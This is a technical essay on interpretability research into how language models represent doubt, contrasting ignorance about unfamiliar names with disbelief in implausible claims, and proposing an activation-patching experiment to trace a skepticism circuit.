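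Suppose a user asks a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The question is plausible, but the model has no information about him. Now suppose the user says that Michael Jordan chilled a drink with fire. The model has plenty of information about Jordan, but the claim is absurd. The model might reply "I'm not sure about that" in both cases, but the first reply should mean that it can't tell, and the second that the claim is probably false. A skepticism circuit would have to produce the second kind of doubt.

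Most research concerns the first kind, mainly because of how researchers measure uncertainty. They don't know how uncertain a model ought to be, so they check an uncertainty score against something with a known answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, found that most work uses whether the model's own answer is correct. Questions about obscure or invented things are a convenient source of wrong answers. For example, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, looked for directions associated with making up facts about unknown entities. A search like this can find what distinguishes questions a model can answer from questions it can't, but the questions don't contain a claim for the model to doubt.

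### Sparse autoencoder features

Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation x,

x ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, called a feature, each a is how active that feature is, and c is a constant. Almost all the a's are zero for any given token. One published autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 features for activations of 4,096 numbers.

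Training minimises

loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term makes the sum resemble the original activation. The second limits how many features the autoencoder can use at once, which encourages it to find directions that are each useful on their own. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers look at the texts where a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "unknown name", which may be wrong or too narrow.

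Researchers can also use a feature to steer a model. Adding αd to an activation strengthens the feature by α. To suppress the feature, they set its a to zero and subtract its contribution from the activation.

### Features for unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. They chose the features that best separated the two groups in their worst category, which excluded any feature that recognised only basketball players.

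In Gemma 2 2B, the best feature for unknown entities was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on three made-up names: the player "Wilson Brown", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". None of these is especially implausible. The Beatles recorded "Yellow Submarine", for example, and could well have chosen a different color. The feature therefore seems to respond to names the model hasn't learned rather than to implausible ones.

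The researchers then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost every question, and strengthening the known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often. When they changed the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction, it declined far less often. They had found the features in the base model, so chat training probably connected an existing signal for unfamiliar names to declining. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

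The vector added in these interventions was about twice as long as the activation. If the two were at right angles, the steered activation would have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the original, far lower than in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on stored confidence. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues used random features at the same strength, but steering this strong can still produce effects that a feature never has in normal use.

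The unknown-entity feature also affects recall. In Gemma 2 2B, attention heads in later layers, such as 18 and 20, retrieve facts from the last token of a name. These heads attend less to that token when the name is unknown, and strengthening the feature reduced their attention even to known names. The features that best distinguish known from unknown names appear around layer 9, well before these heads act. The model therefore seems to detect an unfamiliar name early, and the detection itself weakens recall. Its uncertainty doesn't seem to come from searching for facts and finding none.

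This counts against the simplest by-product account, at least for names. The same feature works for films, cities, songs and players, so a model can have a general signal for one kind of doubt. It could conceivably have a similar signal for implausibility, but this experiment provides no direct evidence for one.

Two further tests looked at how the model expresses uncertainty. In the first, the model was asked whether it was sure it knew an entity and had to answer yes or no. It leaned towards yes even for unknown entities, and steering only slightly changed the gap between the yes and no logits. In the second, the researchers looked for features that distinguish questions the model is about to answer correctly from those it is about to get wrong. The best such feature in Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was most active in passages about undisclosed information, such as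 a fire whose cause remains under investigation. Such a report is incomplete but believable, so this feature also seems to concern ignorance more than disbelief.

### Doubt by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used 30 million features from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates the computation of the model's MLP layers. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing which features activate or suppress which others, then tested parts of it by intervening in the real model.

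When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him. The mechanism appears to have three steps:

1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, which lead the model to decline. Features for unfamiliar names add to this.
2. If the model recognises the subject, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features.
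3. With the "can't answer" features suppressed, the model answers.

Haiku therefore declines to answer by default unless it recognizes the name. Michael Jordan's name activates the known-answer features, which turn off this default, so Haiku replies "Basketball". It declines to answer about Batkin because that name doesn't activate those features.

The researchers tested this by strengthening or suppressing groups of features.

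| Question | Usual response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declines | Strengthen known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Suppress known-answer features | Sometimes gives words such as "Underspecified" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Strengthen unknown-name features | Does not decline |
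| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthen known-answer features | Makes up an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Strongly suppress known-answer features | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy question shows how the mechanism can produce a confident error. Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper by other people. Karpathy is a well-known researcher in the field, and recognition of his name partly activated the known-answer features even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. Those features suppressed the default, and the model made a reasonable guess. Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, is less famous, so the default stayed active and the model answered that it didn't know.

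The third row of the table suggests that the account is incomplete, because strengthening the unknown-name features should have made the model decline. Lindsey and colleagues also needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, so they suspect they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present cases where it succeeded.

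They describe Haiku as skeptical of user requests by default, but this is not a skepticism circuit, because the default doesn't depend on how well a claim fits the world. It applies equally to every request, so it resembles the offset in the formula for skepticism. Recognizing a subject changes the offset for that subject, but this change doesn't depend on how well the claim fits the world either.

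The mechanism could even work against skepticism. If the same features govern how Haiku treats claims, a famous name would suppress doubt about any claim involving that person, even the claim that he chilled a drink with fire. The Karpathy error is a mild version of this, because recognising the person led the model to answer confidently without the relevant information.

Still, the "can't answer" features are good candidates for the last stage of the hypothesised chain. According to Lindsey and colleagues, they are active both when the assistant lacks information and when it questions a user's premise. Doubt from ignorance and doubt from implausibility could arise separately but activate the same features just before the response. If so, suppressing these features would reduce both kinds of doubt, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they have the same source.

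### Replication in a larger model

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), Vicentino repeated Ferrando and colleagues' search on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained to reason. The results are evidence that the signal exists, but not that it is useful for calibration.

The best single autoencoder feature distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a logistic regression probe and 0.859 for a difference of means. The uncertainty ranges for the feature (0.731 to 0.898) and the logistic probe (0.823 to 0.941) overlap, and Vicentino treats the two as statistically indistinguishable. The autoencoder's advantage is therefore that its features are easier to interpret, while researchers who only want to detect unfamiliarity could use a simple probe.

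Steering the single feature did not improve the model's ability to decline the right questions. This is consistent with the large effects in Gemma, because Ferrando and colleagues mainly measured how often the model declined. An intervention that makes a model decline everything has a large effect on that measure without helping the model distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also made Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

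Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of removing random features, which looks like strong evidence for a calibration mechanism. But when Claude checked the answers about known entities, the share of wrong ones had risen from 62% to 77% and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. The remaining responses, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30% to 23%. The intervention had made the model invent more answers. (It is also odd that the model answered only 8% of questions about "known" entities correctly to begin with, so the label may be too generous.)

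Steering may help more with errors a model makes despite knowing the answer than with errors due to missing knowledge. *HACK* (2025) separates the two and reports that steering attention heads reduced only the first kind, as one would expect, since steering can't supply a missing fact. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues instead use the known-entity signal in training, so that the model gains the benefit of steering without anyone intervening while it runs. Neither approach aims to make a model doubt implausible claims.

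An informal experiment posted on a forum offers weak evidence that even very small models detect invented subjects. Its author asked Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B for the freezing point of water on "Planet Xylon" and at standard pressure on Earth. Copying the output of selected attention heads from the Earth question into the Xylon question reduced uncertainty by about 14% in Llama and 7% in Qwen. But the author used few prompts and measured uncertainty by adding up the probabilities of words such as "unknown" and "fictional". The head examined most closely seemed to respond to unusual words.

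### Do accuracy and confidence share the same parts?

The by-product account could still be right about a model's confidence in its answers to ordinary questions. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce its uncertainty. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, using five sets of questions that mostly require recalling facts.

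For each question, they sampled 32 answers and recorded the share that was correct. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the last layer's activation at the end of the question, and used the probe's output as the model's confidence.

The first experiment used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researchers ran each question normally, then ran it with the subject's name blanked out, and then restored one activation at a time from the normal run. Let m be the probability of the right answer and p the probe's confidence. If the same parts produce both, restoring an activation should recover the same fraction of each:

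(m restored − m blanked) / (m normal − m blanked) = (p restored − p blanked) / (p normal − p blanked)

For example, suppose blanking the name lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probe's confidence from 0.8 to 0.2. If restoring one activation raises that probability to 0.5, halfway back to normal, the confidence should also rise halfway, to 0.5.

This prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in m in most cases, across a sample of 100 questions. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with zeros and compared the changes in accuracy and confidence. The two changes were less closely related, with a median R² of 0.33, but the relationship was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and data set. Removing random groups of layers gave a significant correlation in all but one combination.

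Teplica and colleagues conclude that, at least for recall, a model's confidence mostly comes from its own process of answering, which they call "uncertainty introspection". This is moderate evidence against a separate circuit for own-answer confidence. Part of the agreement between confidence and recall comes from their method, though, because they trained the probe to predict accuracy from the activation that leads to the answer. Removing information about the answer from that activation will tend to change both the answer and the probe's prediction. They also removed whole layers, each with many heads or thousands of neurons, so they could have missed a separate circuit that shares a layer with recall.

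The causal tracing experiment excluded questions where the right answer had a probability of 5% or less, since restoring activations can't show which parts of the model support an answer it never gives. This removed the most revealing cases, where the model was confidently wrong. Even among the remaining questions, accuracy and confidence sometimes diverged. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" lowered the probability of the right answer but raised the probe's confidence.

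For studying skepticism, the bigger problem is the choice of task. The questions were all ordinary ones, such as what the official language of Prince Edward Island is. A circuit that responds to implausibility would have stayed inactive, so removing it would have changed neither accuracy nor confidence. Recall tasks can therefore show where confidence about recall comes from, but they can't rule out such a circuit.

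### Removing uncertainty without damaging recall

*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that doubt can be removed without damaging recall, at least for the model's own answers, contrary to what the by-product account predicts.

One study gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions and sorted the answers by whether they were right and whether the model was confident, meaning that it put most of the probability on one option (low entropy). Comparing confident correct answers with uncertain correct ones revealed features tied to uncertainty alone, and comparing them with confident wrong ones revealed features tied to error alone. Some features appeared in both comparisons.

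Suppressing 55 of these mixed features in Llama removed most of the model's uncertainty without reducing its accuracy. Average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205, while accuracy rose slightly, from 61.9% to 63.0%. Suppressing random features had almost no effect. Entropy that low typically means that one option has more than 90% of the probability, yet the model was still wrong 37% of the time.

The result is less decisive than it looks, because the mixed features may work like entropy neurons and only sharpen the prediction the model has already made. The researchers had also excluded any feature whose removal reduced accuracy. Features tied only to uncertainty fit the by-product account better. Suppressing one in Llama's last layer reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

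The categories are also fragile. When Patel and colleagues used a looser cutoff for confidence, only 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed in that category. They didn't correct for testing thousands of features, so some will have passed by chance. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found no single feature for confidence in the much smaller GPT-2. Of 24,576 features in one layer, 307 correlated significantly with correctness, and the strongest correlation was only 0.238. Some of the features correlated with wrong answers responded to hedging language. A model's doubt about its own answers may come from many weak signals rather than a single source that could be removed.

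### Crossing familiarity with plausibility

To distinguish doubt about unfamiliar subjects from doubt about implausible claims, an experiment has to vary the two separately. Haiku's two Michaels and the drinks chilled with ice and fire provide a simple version:

- Michael Jordan chilled a drink with ice yesterday (familiar and ordinary)
- Michael Jordan chilled a drink with fire yesterday (familiar and implausible)
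- Michael Batkin chilled a drink with ice yesterday (unfamiliar and ordinary)
- Michael Batkin chilled a drink with fire yesterday (unfamiliar and implausible)

The by-product account's predictions depend on what goes wrong in recall. The model might hesitate because it recalls nothing about the person, which would be missing recall, or because it recalls that fire heats things, which conflicts with the claim. The table shows what each account predicts if the mechanism it describes is the only source of doubt.

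| Claim | Missing recall | Conflicting recall | Dedicated skepticism circuit | Many heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, ice | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Jordan, fire | Accepts | Doubts | Doubts | Doubts if a heuristic covers it |
| Batkin, ice | Can't tell | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Batkin, fire | Can't tell | Doubts | Doubts | Doubts if a heuristic covers it |

The second and third claims are needed to distinguish the accounts. The first and last would differ greatly under every account, so comparing only those two would not reveal the cause. Entity-recognition experiments compare familiar and unfamiliar names in ordinary questions, and many plausibility experiments vary the event but make the subject an anonymous "someone", so neither kind covers all four cases.

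Some evidence counts against the idea that doubt comes only from missing recall. GPT-4o rejected more false assumptions about politicians singing karaoke than about politicians giving speeches, although the politicians were equally well known in both cases. Likewise, the Llama model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the inverse cube law of gravity could still call it false, although gravity is a very familiar subject. But the model has surely memorised the correct law, so its doubt could come from recalling that law and finding a conflict.

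The drinks avoid part of this problem because no stored fact settles what Michael Jordan did with one yesterday.

In practice, familiarity and plausibility probably both matter. Their effects can be estimated by adding a term to the formula for skepticism:

L = a − b × i − c × u

Here i is 1 for implausible claims and 0 for ordinary ones, and u is 1 for unfamiliar subjects and 0 for familiar ones. In an invented example, L is 3 for Jordan and ice, −1 for Jordan and fire, 2 for Batkin and ice, and −2 for Batkin and fire. Implausibility then lowers L by 4 for either man, and unfamiliarity lowers it by 1 for either claim, so b = 4 and c = 1. If L were instead −4 for Batkin and fire, implausibility would lower it by 6 for Batkin but only 4 for Jordan. That would suggest that a famous name reduces doubt about an absurd claim, as the mechanism in Haiku might lead us to expect.

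The model also needs a "can't tell" option, because ignorance and disbelief can produce the same score if it has to choose between "true" and "false". *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) includes a third option, that a statement is neither true nor false. For the drinks example, "there is no way to know" would be better, since the event either happened or it didn't.

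A real experiment would need hundreds of names. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to create unfamiliar ones. A simple program learns which letters tend to follow each other in real names and generates new names with similar spelling. The researchers then remove any that match existing entities or English words. This makes it unlikely that a model has seen a given name, but doesn't rule it out.

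Dies and colleagues used statements with invented names on 21 models, but most of these statements would need changes to work here. In "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", for example, both places are invented, so the claim is neither plausible nor implausible. The test needs an invented subject in an otherwise familiar situation, such as a bakery in Norminsk that bakes a cake in an oven or a freezer.

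Their results are also a reason to show the model one claim at a time, because unfamiliar names in a prompt can change whether it accepts unrelated claims. They gave models 100 statements about invented things, presented as true, and then asked about real facts. Models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Familiar fictional statements, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, generally had a smaller effect.

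If doubt depends on how plausible a claim is, for both familiar and unfamiliar subjects, missing recall can't fully explain it, but conflicting recall and a dedicated circuit would still predict the same answers. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would have to suppress the components that cause the doubt and check whether the model can still recall what fire does to a drink. They could then repeat the test on cakes, medicines and historical events to see whether different components cause the doubt for each subject or the same ones do every time, as a dedicated circuit requires.

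## How would activation patching trace a path from plausibility to confidence?

A researcher would run a model on two claims that differ in plausibility, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the model's confidence in the second claim changes. The researcher could then repeat this for different tokens, layers and components to trace the effect from the claim to the answer. Several groups have used this method to study recall, grammar and models' confidence in their own answers. Nobody appears to have used it on claims of varying plausibility, so this experiment is a proposal, though most of its parts come from published work.

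### Three runs of the model

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations (the clean run).
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record its answer (the corrupted run).
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt (the patched run).

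If the model answers "Rome" in the second run and "Paris" in the third, the copied activation carries information about the landmark that the model uses.

Patching reveals only the parts of the model that process the difference between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that deal with the two politicians but misses any that make the model name a country in both cases. Similarly, patching between claims can't find a component that adds the same amount of doubt to every claim.

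Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the model's representation of certain words instead of changing the words. Zhang and Nanda found that this can give different results. When they patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as replacing the words did. They also studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The attention heads that copy the right name normally put 58% of their attention on "Mary", but with noise they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. The noise had disrupted the heads as well as removing information, so it is better to patch between two real claims than to add noise.

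### Sufficient or necessary?

Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the activation it replaces. A search for skepticism tries to explain doubt, so the clean prompt is the implausible claim, about a drink chilled with fire, and the corrupted prompt is the plausible claim about ice. If an activation from the fire claim makes the model doubt the ice claim, that activation is sufficient for some doubt. If an activation from the ice claim makes the model stop doubting the fire claim, the doubt depended on the original activation.

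These tests can give opposite results, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. Suppose one component detects that drinks and fire are an odd combination, another detects that fire heats things, and a third lowers confidence only if both are active. Copying either detector's activation into the ice run would have no effect, because the other detector would still be inactive, but changing either one in the fire run would restore confidence. If either detector were enough to lower confidence, copying one into the ice run would lower it, but changing one in the fire run would have no effect, because the other would still be active.

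If doubt comes from many overlapping heuristics, it probably works more like this second arrangement. A researcher who tested only for necessity might then conclude that none of the heuristics matter. Backup components can also make a component look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other parts of a model made up for about 70% of a removed component's effect.

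The two directions can also give different results when there are no such gates. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that noising measures a component's own effect plus an interaction, the part of the effect that depends on what the rest of the model is processing. Denoising leaves out this interaction. The paper ranks attention heads by both measures. In a grammar task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. When the prompts had completely different names, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. This is a strong reason to use claims that differ by only one word.

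### Claims at four levels of plausibility

The proposed stimuli are families of four claims that range from ordinary to impossible or nearly so. Inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink with "yesterday", are more useful as a separate control. These two families show how the design works:

| Claim | six | twelve | thirty | ninety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My neighbour's dog had … puppies | ordinary | unusual | very unlikely | impossible |
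| My neighbour wrote a novel in … days | nearly impossible | very unlikely | unusual | ordinary |

Within a family, the claims differ by one number and have the same length. A number that makes the claim more plausible in one family makes it less plausible in the other. If a component only responds to the word "ninety", its effects will point in opposite directions in the two families and largely cancel. This design also balances word frequency, since each word appears once at each end of the plausibility scale.

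The researchers should check sentence probability separately by writing several wordings of each family, calculating the log-probability that the model under study assigns to every sentence, and choosing a set in which the average is about the same at all four levels. They should also check that the model treats each number as a single token. Otherwise the later words will be at different positions, and it will be unclear which activation to copy where.

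The labels in the table are guesses. About 50 people should rate each claim from 0 to 100, as in Hu and colleagues' study, with each person seeing only one claim from a family. The analysis should then use their average ratings, because the steps between levels won't be equal.

Each claim appears in the user's turn, in neutral wording, followed by a line break and then a question about whether it is true. This order ensures that the activation at the line break can't depend on the question. Using claims about what somebody's neighbour did reduces the role of recall, because no stored fact settles them. Some families of claims should use named people, both familiar and unfamiliar, to separate the effects of unfamiliarity and implausibility.

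In a second set of prompts, the same sentences would appear as the model's own earlier output. Comparing the two sets would test whether the confidence estimate that Kumaran and colleagues found after a model's own answers also forms after other people's claims.

A reasonable dataset would have 200 families, or 800 claims, on subjects such as animals, cooking, work and travel. Half would be used to find components and half to test them, with at least one subject appearing only in the test half. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts when searching for components and a wide range of prompts when confirming a circuit. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) also advises using several sets of prompts.

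*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) may have the closest published design. In its experiment, models rate statements and reworded versions of them on a seven-point scale. The researchers patch activations between the two versions, but only at the last token before the answer, so they can't show whether a judgment forms earlier. They also vary the wording of the statements, not their plausibility.

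### Measuring confidence in the claim

The main measure, L, is the log-odds of "True" against "False" when the model answers the question. Models may favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers should ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, as in *Represented but misread* (2026). That study generally limited patching to models whose base versions put at least 30% of their probability on the two answer words. *Test, then Route* (2026) applies the same minimum to each patched run when it counts changed answers, which excludes patches that wreck the output.

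Measuring the probability of "True" instead would make some doubt hard to detect. If the model gives the claim about ninety puppies a 5% chance of being true, a component can't lower that by more than five percentage points, however strong its effect. Zhang and Nanda found this problem in the experiment with John and Mary, where one head made the right name less likely. The corrupted prompt had already lowered that name's probability to about 3%, so the head's effect on the probability looked negligible, but it was visible in the logit difference. A component that causes doubt also makes an answer less likely, so a search for skepticism could easily miss it in the same way.

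The researchers should also ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 9. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested six models on the more common scale from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, so that scale is less precise than it looks. Each single-digit score is one token with its own logit, so the researchers can see the logits change even when the model's chosen score stays the same.

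The model must use the whole scale, because if it gives every claim a 9, the scores contain no differences to trace. One possible rule is that low scores (0 to 3), middle scores (4 to 6) and high scores (7 to 9) must each make up at least 10% of the answers in a pilot test. Gemma 3 27B would be a sensible first choice because it used both ends of the scale when Kumaran and colleagues asked it about its own answers. It may behave differently with other people's claims.

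The prompt should also offer "can't tell" as an answer, at least in a separate run, so that the researchers don't mistake a lack of information about the neighbour for doubt.

### First the slope, then the probes

The experiment begins with the unmodified model. Let i be how far a claim's average human rating falls below that of the ordinary version in its family, in units of 30 points. If people rate four claims at 95, 65, 35 and 5, their values of i are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The slope is

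b = −Σ(i − ī)(L − L̄) / Σ(i − ī)²

where ī and L̄ are averages over the claims. Suppose the model's log-odds for the four claims are 3, 1, −1 and −3, which correspond to probabilities of about 95%, 73%, 27% and 5%. Then b is 2, so each step of implausibility costs two units of log-odds. A regression that also includes sentence probability would show whether any remaining difference in wording explains part of the slope. If the slope is close to zero, the model's answers contain no skepticism to trace, and the experiment should stop.

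To find where the model represents plausibility, the researchers next train a linear probe at each layer to predict i from the activation at the line break, then test it on families excluded from its training. The results show which layers to examine first, but not whether the model uses the information.

Lepori and colleagues found that models separated probable events from impossible ones in earlier layers than they separated probable events from improbable ones. Patching between prompts with six and ninety puppies might therefore work at an earlier layer than patching between prompts with six and twelve. If both worked only at the same late layer, the patches might be changing something closer to the final answer than plausibility is.

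### Swapping activations after the claim

The line break after the claim is the natural place to start, because that is where Gemma seems to store confidence in its own answers. The researchers copy its residual stream from one claim, the donor, into the run on another claim, the recipient, one layer at a time. They measure the share of the difference in confidence that the copied activation carries:

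share = (L patched − L recipient) / (L donor − L recipient)

*Test, then Route* uses the same formula for a different task. A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a share of 1 means the recipient claim now gets the donor's confidence.

In an invented example, the model's log-odds are 3 for a claim about six puppies and −3 for one about ninety. Copying the line break's activation from the ninety-puppy claim into the six-puppy claim lowers the log-odds from 3 to 1.5. That drop is (1.5 − 3) / (−3 − 3), or 25%, of the difference in log-odds between the two claims. Kumaran and colleagues also recovered only part of the lost confidence when they restored the line break's activation at one layer.

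Suppose that copying in the opposite direction raises the log-odds for ninety puppies from −3 to 0. The share is then (0 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 50%. The patch changes the log-odds by 1.5 in one direction and by 3 in the other, and the difference is the interaction that Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe. In this example, the activation has a stronger effect when the rest of the model is processing an implausible claim. The researchers should report both shares, because an average of 37.5% would hide this difference.

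Two controls are essential. The first patches the token just after the line break, which had no effect in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. The second uses a donor claim from another family at the same level of plausibility. For example, the researchers could copy the activation at the line break from the claim about a novel written in ninety days into the claim about six puppies. Both claims are ordinary, so confidence should hardly change. If the log-odds still fall from 3 to 2.6, 0.4 of the drop in the main experiment comes from inserting an activation from a claim about a different subject.

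Using the claim about a novel written in six days as the donor is a stricter test, because it has the same number as the ordinary puppy claim but is nearly impossible. If its activation lowers the model's confidence that the dog had six puppies, the effect can't come from the number or from anything specific to dogs.

Researchers often use "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching. In a stricter sense, which Kumaran and colleagues trace to earlier work by Geiger and colleagues, it is a test of whether an activation represents a particular concept. The researchers first write down how the concept should affect the output, then check whether swapping the activation changes the output in that way. For skepticism, a simple prediction is

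L patched = L recipient + m × (L donor − L recipient)

where m is the share. With m at 25%, donors from the four levels should give the ordinary puppy claim log-odds of 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5. If the activation showed only whether a claim was odd, all three implausible donors would have about the same effect, and the results might be 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Swapping between all pairs of levels therefore tests whether the doubt comes in degrees. The value of m can differ between recipients because of interactions, so the researchers should estimate it separately for each recipient level.

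They could also copy only the plausibility direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If r is the recipient's activation, d the donor's, and v the direction, the new activation is

r + [(d · v − r · v) / (v · v)] × v

In the earlier example with v = (4, 0), washing hair with shampoo had the activation (4, 3) and washing it with a rainbow had (2, 5). Giving the shampoo claim the rainbow claim's plausibility changes only the first number, so its activation becomes (2, 3). If the model's confidence then changes, that is better evidence that plausibility affects confidence than the same change after swapping the whole activation. However, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) warns that patching a single direction can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for that information.

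### Following the path to the answer

If the swaps work, the next question is which components write plausibility to the line break and which ones later use it. A large model has thousands of candidates, and exact patching needs a separate run for each. Attribution patching is a faster screen that estimates all the effects from one set of gradients:

estimated change in L = (donor activation − recipient activation) · gradient of L

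The formula assumes that L keeps responding at the same rate all the way to the donor's activation. It may not, so *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) treats exact patching as the reference. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a variant called EAP-IG-inputs had the best average results on a benchmark for finding circuits. This variant is related to the method Zhao and colleagues used. Whichever method the researchers use, they should patch the highest-scoring components exactly before treating them as part of a circuit.

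Ordinary patching changes a component's effect on everything that comes after it. Path patching limits the change to one connection. To test whether head A affects a later MLP layer B, the researchers take three steps:

1. Run the donor claim and save A's output.
2. Run the recipient claim, use A's donor output only when calculating B's input, and save B's new output.
3. Run the recipient claim again with B's new output in place, and measure L.

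Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two arrangements that look identical in ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects the answer only through component B. In the second, A affects the answer directly, and B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens that effect. They can tell the two apart by patching only the direct connection from A to the answer, which changes nothing if A works only through B.

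Activation patching can test whether a model's representation of plausibility affects its confidence. Suppose component A writes plausibility to the line break and component B turns it into confidence. Patching the path from A through B should then change the model's answer, while patching A's other connections should have little effect. If A instead affects the answer through many unrelated components, a dedicated circuit seems less likely.

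The researchers can also block attention between tokens, as Kumaran and colleagues did across 12 consecutive layers at a time. The question should be very short, so that few other tokens can carry the information around the blocked connection.

A model's answer can stay the same even when its internal judgment has changed. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that a judgment can remain readable even when the stated verdict changes, and that the disruption arises late in the network. The researchers should therefore train a second probe for claim confidence and record its output in the later layers during every patch. If patching plausibility changes the probe's output but not the answer, the effect reaches the model's internal confidence but not its response.

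Finally, they should test the components together. They could set everything outside the proposed circuit to its activations from the ordinary claim and measure how much of the slope remains. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on their overconfidence circuit. The 2,000 to 3,000 highest-scoring connections were enough to reproduce 70% of the effect, and keeping more raised the share until it levelled off above 85%. Researchers can't simply add up the shares of individual components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had a smaller effect than ablating only the 26 heads in a known circuit.

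### A worked example

The table continues the invented example and shows the log-odds that a claim is true. One component of the model, the offset component, always subtracts 1. Another, the slope component, subtracts 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the four levels. Other parts of the model account for the remaining effect of implausibility.

| Claim | Intact model | Offset component set to zero | Slope component set to its value for ordinary claims | Slope component set to its average |
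|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| unusual | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| very unlikely | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| impossible | −3 | −2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| **slope b** | **2** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

Setting the offset component to zero raises confidence in every claim by 1 and leaves the slope at 2. Setting the slope component to its value for ordinary claims leaves confidence in the ordinary claim at 3 and raises confidence in the others by 1, 2 and 3. This halves the slope, so the component carries half the effect of plausibility on confidence.

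How researchers remove a component greatly affects what they find. The offset component does the same thing at every level, so swapping its activation between claims changes nothing, and replacing the activation with its average, a common form of ablation, also has no effect. To find the component, researchers have to set its activation to zero or replace it with one from a prompt that contains no claim. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, so a prompt without a claim is probably the safer choice.

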